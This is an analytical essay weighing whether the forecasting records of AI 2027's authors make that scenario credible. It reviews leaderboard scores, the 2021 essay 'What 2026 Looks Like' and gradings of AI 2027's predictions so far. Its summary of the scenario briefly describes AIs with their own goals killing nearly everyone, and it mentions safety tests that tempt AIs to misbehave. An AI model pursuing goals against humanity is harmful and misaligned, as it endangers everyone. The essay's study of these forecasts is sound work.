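# Do the authors' forecasting records make the AI 2027 scenario credible?

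## How were forecasting records used to support AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, published online on 3 April 2025. Its authors intend it as a forecast, giving their best guess at what superhuman AI might do to the world. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

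Lifland summarised the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode from August 2026. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that get steadily better at programming through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and soon afterwards AI takes over all of the company's coding. AI then automates the rest of AI research, and within about a year of the coding milestone there is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues, and AIs that have their own goals kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and succeeds in giving its AIs the goals it intended.

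Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, though journalists often mean something vaguer, such as "human-level" AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement, up to superintelligence. In the scenario, takeoff starts with the superhuman coder. Lifland defined that milestone in a podcast interview, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), as a system as good as the best human programmer and much faster and cheaper. Such a system would let researchers run experiments that currently take too long to code. Faster research would then produce AI that is better at research, which would speed up research further.

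Kokotajlo calls the format a scenario forecast, meaning a detailed story of one possible future, with the author's best guess at each step, instead of a list of probabilities. The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again.

### The year in the title

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely. A reader could easily take the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027, which is a stronger claim. The median, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, can be a good deal later than the mode. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when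 the running total first passes 50%.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disclosed that Kokotajlo's median for the start of the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The others, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s; Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and partly because, as Lifland admitted to AXRP, moving everything back a year would have been a lot of work.

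The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives its author's view and not the institute's, explains why the two measures differ. Someone who always writes down the most plausible next step leaves out wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws, because each is unlikely. Some of them will happen anyway, and a surprise can delay a project by more than a lucky break can speed it up. Lifland made a similar point. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely story for each month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%.

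The authors were sometimes less careful in public. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in an article syndicated in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so." In November 2025 the team added a note at the top of the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

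### Where the records come in

AI 2027 says on its first screen that the scenario was informed by trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and, last, "previous forecasting successes". Further down, the site says that Kokotajlo's earlier AI predictions "have held up well" and that Lifland "ranks #1 on the RAND Forecasting Initiative all-time leaderboard". The RAND Forecasting Initiative, earlier called CSET-Foretell and then INFER, is a platform where people forecast the probability of world events and are scored for accuracy. The notes on Larsen and Dean list policy work, safety research and a computer science degree, so the argument from past forecasts rests on the records of two of the five authors.

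Kokotajlo's predictions come from an essay of August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which told the story of AI year by year up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues bring it up in a passage on why anyone should attempt a scenario like theirs. They first call the task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. Then they mention the earlier attempt, which "got many things wrong" and was nevertheless "surprisingly successful". They give four hits:

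- chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers
- inference scaling, where developers spend more computing power on each answer
- sweeping American controls on the export of AI chips
- training runs costing $100 million

In context, this claim is fairly modest. The passage uses the record to show that a detailed scenario can turn out to be useful, without saying that this one will come true. The short biographies don't include that qualification. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also says the scenario "held up well", and the organization was still using the phrase to introduce Kokotajlo in 2026.

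Alexander promoted the 2021 essay much more strongly. He opened with it and declared "He got it all right" before qualifying the claim: "Okay, not literally all." The essay had put the chip controls in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted never arrived, and the period it covered from mid-2025 onwards was still to come. Alexander excused the errors by pointing out how early the essay was, but he slightly exaggerated that too, dating it two years before ChatGPT when the gap was about fifteen months.

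Two of those misses are timing errors of about two years each, and AI 2027 placed its takeoff less than three years ahead. In both cases the events happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, so the misses are poor evidence that he habitually expects things too soon. But they are still large compared with the precision that a month-by-month story needs.

Alexander also called Lifland a superforecaster. The word strictly means someone whom the company Good Judgment has designated for accuracy on its questions, though people also use it for any top-ranked forecaster. Alexander cited a third record, that of Jonas Vollmer, an investor who also handles the team's operations. He described the early stake Vollmer's fund took in Anthropic as a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting". He then wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time". This is an odd way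 to end a case for the team's skill, since whatever part of the 2021 result was luck is no reason to trust AI 2027.

### What readers took from them

People can cite a good forecasting record to argue that a forecast is worth reading or that it is probably right. The first claim needs little support, because even a small chance of something as drastic as AI 2027 is reason enough to spend an afternoon on it. Most of the people who publicly cited the records claimed only that the scenario was worth reading, although they sometimes worded this too strongly.

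The New York Times article introduced Lifland as a researcher with "a track record of accurately forecasting world events" and reported that a number of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions "proved prescient". Its author concluded that this kind of forecasting is worth doing, but he doubted that superhuman coders would go on to pick up the other skills general intelligence requires, which is a central step in the scenario. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Farhadi's objection concerns the content of the forecast, so a forecaster's leaderboard position does not answer it.

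Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, a newsletter for the same paper, gave three reasons to take the scenario seriously and cited the 2021 forecast under the first. He drew a different inference from it, that "aggressive predictions", Kokotajlo's among them, had been better guides than cautious ones. Because this reasoning credits bold forecasts in general, it would equally support one from somebody with no record. Douthat concluded that readers should be open to "high strangeness" but should not expect a future exactly like the one in AI 2027.

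Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who interviewed the two authors for the Lawfare podcast, spoke of their "forecasting acumen" and told Kokotajlo that he was no stranger to "really accurate AI predictions". He then asked what made these scenarios worthy of study. Without mentioning his record, Kokotajlo started to go through the milestones and how long each might take, an answer listeners can check.

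80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made the boldest use of the forecasting records in a popular video about the scenario. The presenter introduces Kokotajlo as "very early and very right about what's happening next in AI". He names four of Kokotajlo's correct predictions from 2021 and none of the incorrect ones, then moves straight on to the new forecast with the word "so". Even here nobody says outright that AI 2027 is probably correct, but a viewer who knew only this introduction would have little reason to doubt it.

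Forecasting records mattered to some ordinary readers. One blogger wrote that he would normally have laughed at a forecast like AI 2027 and read it only because of the 2021 predictions. He remained sceptical because he thought those predictions were often slightly off in timing or detail, and that slight errors matter when the claim is AGI within about two years. Another reader, commenting on Lifland's old review of his own competition results, urged him to publish a new version because it would make AI 2027 more credible.

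MIRI's essayist recommended AI 2027 to many people without appealing to forecasting records. His reasons were that the authors "clearly did their homework" and that the scenario's outlook matched his own.

### The argument in steps

Nobody quoted so far sets the argument out in full. Put together from its pieces, it goes something like this:

1. Lifland and Kokotajlo have forecast well before.
2. They did so through skill, and the skill persists.
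3. It extends to the arrival of AGI and the speed of takeoff.
4. So their scenario deserves more weight than the same scenario from an unknown author.

The two records best support different steps of the argument. Lifland's ranking comes from many questions with definite answers due within weeks or months. Luck tends to even out over many questions, so a high rank is decent evidence for the second step. It is weaker evidence for the third, because AGI is far removed from most questions on forecasting platforms. Kokotajlo's record is nearly the reverse. His essay was about AI and covered five years, which makes it much closer to the subject of AI 2027, but it is only one essay, and one success is hard to tell apart from a lucky guess.

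In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" in his earlier predictions, which Collier, an editor, found "frighteningly accurate". He said he made them by taking the technology that existed, asking what the obvious next step would be, and repeating the question from there, and that AI 2027 used a very similar method. This is probably the best support he offers for treating the earlier predictions as evidence of AI 2027's credibility, since he could reuse the method but couldn't count on being lucky again.

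The third step concerns AI takeoff, but the 2021 essay contains no takeoff forecast that anyone could score. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the essay past 2026. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast on the day AI 2027 launched that he "chickened out" when he reached 2027, because the automation of AI research was beginning to accelerate in his story and everything became too uncertain. He deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

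AI 2027 makes the same distinction. Its text, as reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, calls the forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows. It says progress over 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted, so one year of the story might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because that is the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

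A reader who would give a stranger's story of AGI by the end of 2027 a 3% chance, for example, might triple that to 9% after learning of the forecasting records. That would be plenty to justify reading some fifty pages, but she would still think the story probably won't come true. The details of the plot deserve even less confidence, because each one is another thing that has to come true. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with.

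The forecasting records could also give only limited support to the date in the title. A reader who trusted Kokotajlo completely in April 2025, and so adopted his probabilities, would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%. A reader who did the same with Lifland would have had a median three years later than Kokotajlo's.

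## What does Eli Lifland's forecasting record show?

Lifland's forecasting record is directly relevant to AI 2027. He told AXRP that towards the end of the project he specialised in its takeoff forecasts and its timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach stated milestones. He built most of his record on public forecasting platforms between 2020 and 2022.

### How the scoring works

The standard measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, in which lower is better. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability forecast for each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, uses rain as an example. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it rains. Someone who says 50% scores 0.50 whether or not it rains. Scores range from 0 for a perfect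 forecast to 2 for a completely confident mistake.

Some questions are much easier than others, so platforms usually compare each forecaster with the crowd. If the crowd said 50% and it rained, the 80% forecaster gets a relative score of 0.08 − 0.50 = −0.42. A negative score means she beat the crowd. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), its leaderboards generally use a relative score of this kind. Only a forecaster's last forecast of each day counts, and anyone who quits a question gets no score for later days.

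The relative scores add up over time, so a person's leaderboard rank depends on how many questions they forecast as well as how accurate they are. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.03 on each of 100 questions scores −3 and outranks someone who beats it by 0.10 on each of 20 questions and scores −2.

Luck matters a great deal on any one question. The statistician Aldous splits a forecaster's expected score, counting both outcomes, into two parts, 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)², where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first part is the same for every forecaster, so only the second depends on skill. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who knows this expects to score 0.42, against 0.50 for someone who always says 50%. But on the three days in ten when it stays dry, the better forecaster scores 0.98 and the other still scores 0.50. This is why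 Atanasov (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, defines skill as consistently strong relative performance across many questions.

### His results

Lifland started the team Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere on what later became RAND's platform. Samotsvety reports that the team won the 2020 season with a score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and the 2021 season with −3.259, against −0.889 (lower is better). The platform's own "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267 in 2021. The field was fairly small, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked 152 people in the first season and 397 in the second, but two wins by such margins are hard to put down to luck.

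Lifland's individual rank in the first season is less clear, because Samotsvety gives two versions. Its summary of team results lists the three founders as fifth, sixth and seventh, while Lifland's own entry lists him as first in both seasons. The platform may have rescored the season after the team wrote its summary. Even sixth out of 152 would be a very good result.

The same entry lists Lifland first on the all-time leaderboard as of February 2024, and AI 2027 repeated the claim in April 2025. His team had cut back its forecasting on the platform by 2022, so his rank probably came mainly from forecasts he made in 2020 and 2021. All-time ranks did change. His teammate Molly Hickman was in the top three in January 2024, while a short FAS biography, *Molly Hickman*, lists her fifth. RAND has since shut the platform down after seven seasons and 298 scored questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative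 keeps the final standings in a read-only archive.

His results elsewhere are good but less exceptional. On Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company Good Judgment, his Brier score was 0.23 against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters. Lifland has said the gap is a bit inflated, because he sometimes picked questions after other forecasters told him the crowd looked very wrong on them. Samotsvety lists the ratio of score to median for twelve of its members, and Lifland's 0.76 ties for ninth. The members answered different questions, so the ranking is only a rough guide, but he doesn't stand out in it. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, he came second in a 2021 tournament run with The Economist and was first in the Salk tournament, on COVID vaccines, as of September 2022. Across all his Metaculus questions, he did about as well as the site's combined community forecast, measured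 when each question closed.

This record doesn't make Lifland a superforecaster in the strict sense. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute. Samotsvety marks eight members as Superforecasters, and Lifland isn't among them. His entry dates from 2023, so he could have earned the title later, but Alexander more likely used the word loosely.

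### What the questions asked

The RAND Forecasting Initiative published Lifland's score on each question. Twenty of them come from the 2020 season, and another RAND list covers twenty that ended in January and February 2022. Some of his larger wins and losses were:

| What forecasters had to predict | Lifland's score relative to the crowd |
|---|---|
| How many top Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls in 2021 | −0.291 |
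| New funding for facial recognition companies, second half of 2020 | −0.269 |
| US job postings requiring machine learning skills, second half of 2021 | −0.207 |
| Whether Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm by March 2022 | −0.188 |
| Whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 | −0.130 |
| AI papers posted on arXiv, second half of 2021 | +0.072 |
| Share of US AI publications with a Chinese co-author in 2021 | +0.091 |
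| Share of software job postings allowing remote work, third quarter of 2020 | +0.146 |
| Share of O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, going to Chinese nationals, third quarter of 2020 | +0.223 |

He beat the crowd on 28 of the 40 questions, 14 in each group. Someone with an even chance of beating it on each question would have less than a 1% chance of doing that well. The real probability is somewhat higher because the questions overlap (several are about technology funding, for instance). In the 2022 group, five of the twenty questions supplied about 70% of his total gains. On many of the others, such as whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign ship in the South China Sea, he and the crowd scored almost the same.

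Judging by the periods they cover, most of these questions required forecasts about three to six months ahead. Few could have stayed open for much more than a year. One asked for the opening price of GameStop stock on a particular Tuesday. Some had titles about change "over the next three years", but RAND scored them in instalments, based on what happened in a given year or half-year.

Twelve of the forty questions mention AI or machine learning, but they are about papers, jobs, grants, press releases and news coverage, and none is about what AI systems would be able to do. A forecaster could do very well on these by looking up last year's figure and adjusting it sensibly, but that wouldn't help much in predicting the date of the first superhuman coder.

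### His record on AI itself

Lifland's results were closer to average in public contests on forecasting AI capabilities. He came 70th out of 146 in Arising Intelligence 2022, a contest on the site Hypermind. In Forecasting AI Progress, a Metaculus tournament, he came 15th, a rank he thought unimpressive because so few people had answered each question. He also thought the tournament mostly tested whether people could extend a trend line and put sensible error bars on it.

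Two large misses hurt Lifland's Hypermind result. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes his July 2022 admission that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. He blamed himself for overlooking the easy improvements that researchers were likely to find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models, and for giving too little weight to how quickly AI had mastered earlier language benchmarks. He then moved his median for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in 2025, eight years before his revised median.

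Lifland finished first on questions about visas and chip exports but still made large errors about AI progress, even on questions due to be settled within a year. These errors don't suggest that he habitually expects too much of AI.

Lifland helped run the AI 2025 survey, a newer test that might have shown how good he is at forecasting now. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that it drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. That was appropriate, but it means he has no public score. Among his colleagues, Vollmer came 10th of 413, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the questions were harder, and ranked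 8th of the 138 people who did so. He and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's median forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were close on RE-Bench (1.1 against a result of 1.13) and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%). They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and much too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). People who expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so a good score on a year of AI questions did little to show whose timeline was right.

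### Samotsvety's forecasts of AGI

Lifland's team also forecast the arrival of AGI in September 2022. Samotsvety (2022) combined the answers of eleven forecasters into a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. The team defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would.

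Four months later, Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The eight forecasters' median years ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. The group's estimate for late 2042 had therefore risen from one in three to roughly even odds. Some of the rise may come from a changed definition, since AGI now meant a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask the machine. The group attributed the change to further thought about the arguments and time spent with the newest AI systems. It also warned that its track record came mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months.

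Along with the 2022 forecasts, Lifland published a ranking of whose forecasts of AI's existential risk he would defer to. His first choice was people with generally great judgment who had spent "a ton of time" on the subject, and he named Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Samotsvety came second and superforecasters third. By that standard, Lifland's competition results are evidence of judgment, but the time he spent working on AI 2027, more than a year, matters at least as much.

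### From 2060 to 2031

Lifland's AGI median moved much further than the team's. The AI Futures Project has published both men's past medians with the reasons for each change. Lifland's 2021 and 2022 figures were originally for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, which isn't quite the same as AGI.

| Date | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Why Lifland moved |
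|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 2029 | (starting point) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 2029 | Surprise at MATH and MMLU, among other reasons |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 2027 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 2027 | Early versions of the AI 2027 timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
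| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | The finished model, which he only partly trusted |

Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland sensibly chose a later median, 2030, because the model might be wrong and other methods gave later dates. He then added a year for AGI. In 2026 he said that 2030 still looked closer to right than the model's dates.

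Lifland won the 2021 season while his median was around 2060. Anyone who had cited his ranking then as a reason to trust his view of AGI would have been arguing for a date almost 30 years later than the one he held in April 2025. He had good reasons to change his mind, and the most accurate forecasters do tend to update more often than others, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative tells its members. But all five of his revisions up to April 2025 went in the same direction. Someone whose estimate already reflects the evidence should expect to revise it later about as often as earlier, so a run like this suggests he was slow to catch up. (His median has since moved later again.)

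The table also shows that the two records are far from independent support for AI 2027. In 2021 the two men's medians were 31 years apart, and by April 2025 they were three years apart, almost entirely because Lifland had changed his. He said in 2022 that Kokotajlo's work was one of his reasons for moving to 2050, and by 2024 he was working alongside Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, in turn, moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, had developed. Their agreement would be decent evidence for their forecasts if they had worked separately, but it counts for less because they had been persuading each other.

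## How accurate have "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027 been so far?

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, for a workshop on writing detailed stories about the future of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued like that up to 2026. He admitted he'd had to make a lot up, and said he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

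### What the essay predicted

In "What 2026 Looks Like", the big AI companies fine-tune their models into chatbots in 2022, which are fun to talk to but erratic. Programmers start building what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, programs that chain together many calls to a model, using the output of one as the input of another. By 2023 the largest models take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and they earn that back within about a year. In 2024 nobody trains anything much bigger. The hype fades, new factories ease a chip shortage, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs.

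"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about the size of their models and more about "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". It also predicted that an AI would learn to play Diplomacy as well as human experts that year, and that companies would use the same technique to build the AI assistants that would finally take off in 2026. By then, hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, but the world economy would grow no faster than before.

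Much of "What 2026 Looks Like" is about politics. In its scenario, political campaigns and governments train models to write whatever shifts public opinion the way they want. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and most people stay inside one of them. Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment processor.

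### How it did

In February 2025, a few weeks before AI 2027 came out, one reader graded 35 predictions from the 2022 to 2024 chapters of "What 2026 Looks Like". The reader gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness and a difficulty rating from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on), and marked 7 of 9 predictions fully correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

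Those rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, but the post lists the totals as 19, 8 and 6. It also gives the average correctness score as 1.43, when the rows average 1.34. These discrepancies don't change the overall impression, but the grader spent only about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author.

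Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society. The grader was most impressed by the predictions that revenue would soon cover training costs, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that the largest training run would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. The worst misses were the predictions of fading hype in 2024 and of new chip factories. Only seven factories had opened since 2022, and none could make the most advanced chips. The grader also thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI.

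Kokotajlo's own review, in his interview with Collier, is the fullest for 2025 and 2026. He correctly predicted that AI agents would arrive in 2025 and that 2026 would be the year of the assistant. He was also right that safety researchers would set up situations that tempted AIs to misbehave, and that people would argue about what the results meant. He thinks he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

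"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that developers would make agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. It didn't account for the cost of processing the huge number of images in a video game, or for how few customers would pay for a model to play one. It also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, and the separate internets it predicted never appeared.

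He said he "basically missed" on propaganda, but later in the conversation wondered whether it might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That's possible, but a prediction shouldn't be counted as correct without evidence that it came true, so this should count as a miss.

### What the hits prove

"What 2026 Looks Like" got an impressive amount right for an essay written in 2021, but it is hard to judge how impressive because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities. Without them, nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether he was 90% sure of the chip controls or included them to fill out the story.

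The 35 predictions also depend on one another. Kokotajlo wrote each year's predictions assuming the previous year's had come true, so one correct guess could lead to several correct predictions. Anyone who correctly guessed in 2021 that companies would keep building much larger language models would probably also have predicted expensive training runs, a shortage of chips, chatbots and hype.

The score also depends on how predictions are counted. "The hype is building" counted as one prediction, the same as the prediction about the size of the largest training run. When the grader asked an AI model to list the predictions for 2022 and 2023, it found two that the grader had missed, including one that contained the word "predict". One commenter also disputed a grade, calling the prediction about fading hype "completely on the money" although the grader had picked it out as one of the worst.

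Selection is another problem, since people talk about the essay today because it did well. If twenty people had written similar essays, each with a 10% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did, and people would remember that one. With only three such essays, the chance falls to 27%.

The real number was probably closer to three than to twenty. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who asked for somebody to write a story like this and admitted that he could only do it himself for a very fast takeoff. Other people made less detailed attempts. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) scores one of these, a year-by-year list of predictions. The first, that a post written by AI would become popular on the forum LessWrong in 2022, got a "probably D". Kokotajlo predicted much the same for 2025, and he doesn't think it happened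 either.

If critics used hindsight to hold the errors in "What 2026 Looks Like" against him, Kokotajlo challenged them to produce their own story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test of whether he forecast better than his critics. But if hardly anyone else wrote such a detailed forecast in 2021, passing that test doesn't show how much to trust his next forecast.

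It also matters whether well-informed people expected the same things in 2021, and some apparently did. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him the essay seemed about right, and that it was less wild to insiders than to everyone else. In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that many readers who thought transformative AI was more than 20 years away had probably reacted the same way.

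This weakens "What 2026 Looks Like" as evidence for AI 2027. If people who expected AGI in 2030 and people who expected it in 2045 both found the story plausible up to 2026, its success doesn't show which group was right. Kokotajlo replied that the 2045 group hadn't noticed where the story was going. He argued that by 2026 the AIs in the story already had weak versions of the abilities needed to speed up AI research. In his unfinished draft of the next chapter, AI took over the world in 2027. He may be right about what the story implied, but that implication is still untested.

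One reader asked Kokotajlo whether his real advantage had been paying attention to the right things before other people did. He answered that unusually good predictions usually come from looking where nobody else is looking and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way. He deserves credit for doing that, but by 2025 a great many people were watching AI closely, so he could no longer expect the same advantage.

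### How AI 2027 is doing

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarizes the results with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress is on schedule.

For example, the authors count 1.75 years from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the automation of coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years, so coding would be automated in about August 2027. At 65% of the pace, coding would be automated in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

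In February 2026 the authors put the multiplier at about 65%. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase came from new data, but the authors had also changed the method, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly, and late-2025 computing power, where it had mostly done well.

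Most of the results below come from these two gradings. The revenue figure for September 2026 comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
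| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

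The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks. The best score was already 72% when AI 2027 came out, so AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But AI 2027 underestimated revenue, which by September 2026 was about 70% above the prediction.

AI 2027's time horizon prediction was accurate in the underlying forecasting model but too fast in the published graph. Time horizon, a measure used by the research nonprofit METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. For coding tasks at 80% success, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their forecasting model that matched the scenario. But the graph they had published with AI 2027 contained an error and showed a faster curve, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that. The first comparison is a fair test of the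 forecasting model, but readers in April 2025 had only the graph.

Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, is the measure most closely tied to takeoff, and it was well behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because the team wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, the team thought uplift had only just reached its original starting estimate. This was a serious miss because the rest of the scenario depends much more on uplift than on any company's revenue.

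In the August grading, AI 2027's biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey the authors had chosen to track it showed no increase, although they suspect they picked a bad survey. This error and the one on China repeat the pattern of the 2021 essay, where Kokotajlo did better on the technology than on how people and governments would react to it. Both of the scenario's endings depend on such reactions, so its record so far gives little support to either.

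### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had more or less happened by the end of September, which its author called one month behind. Because the scenario was only about five months old in August, a one-month delay means that events moved at roughly 83% of the predicted speed. The author also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

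FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to AI 2027's original timelines forecast, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it was the most conservative contributor and had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, its reviewer found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events (*AI 2027 Update*, April 2026). In the scenario, an AI trained to write code also turns out to be a good hacker, and its developer keeps a later model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to the model to about 40 organisations.

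Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocked. Both involve politics and AI safety, but the events are quite different, and a reviewer who searches a long story for parallels with the news will usually find some. FutureSearch conceded that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It also noted that China, which has a major role in the scenario, had been almost absent from the real events. It moved its own forecast for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

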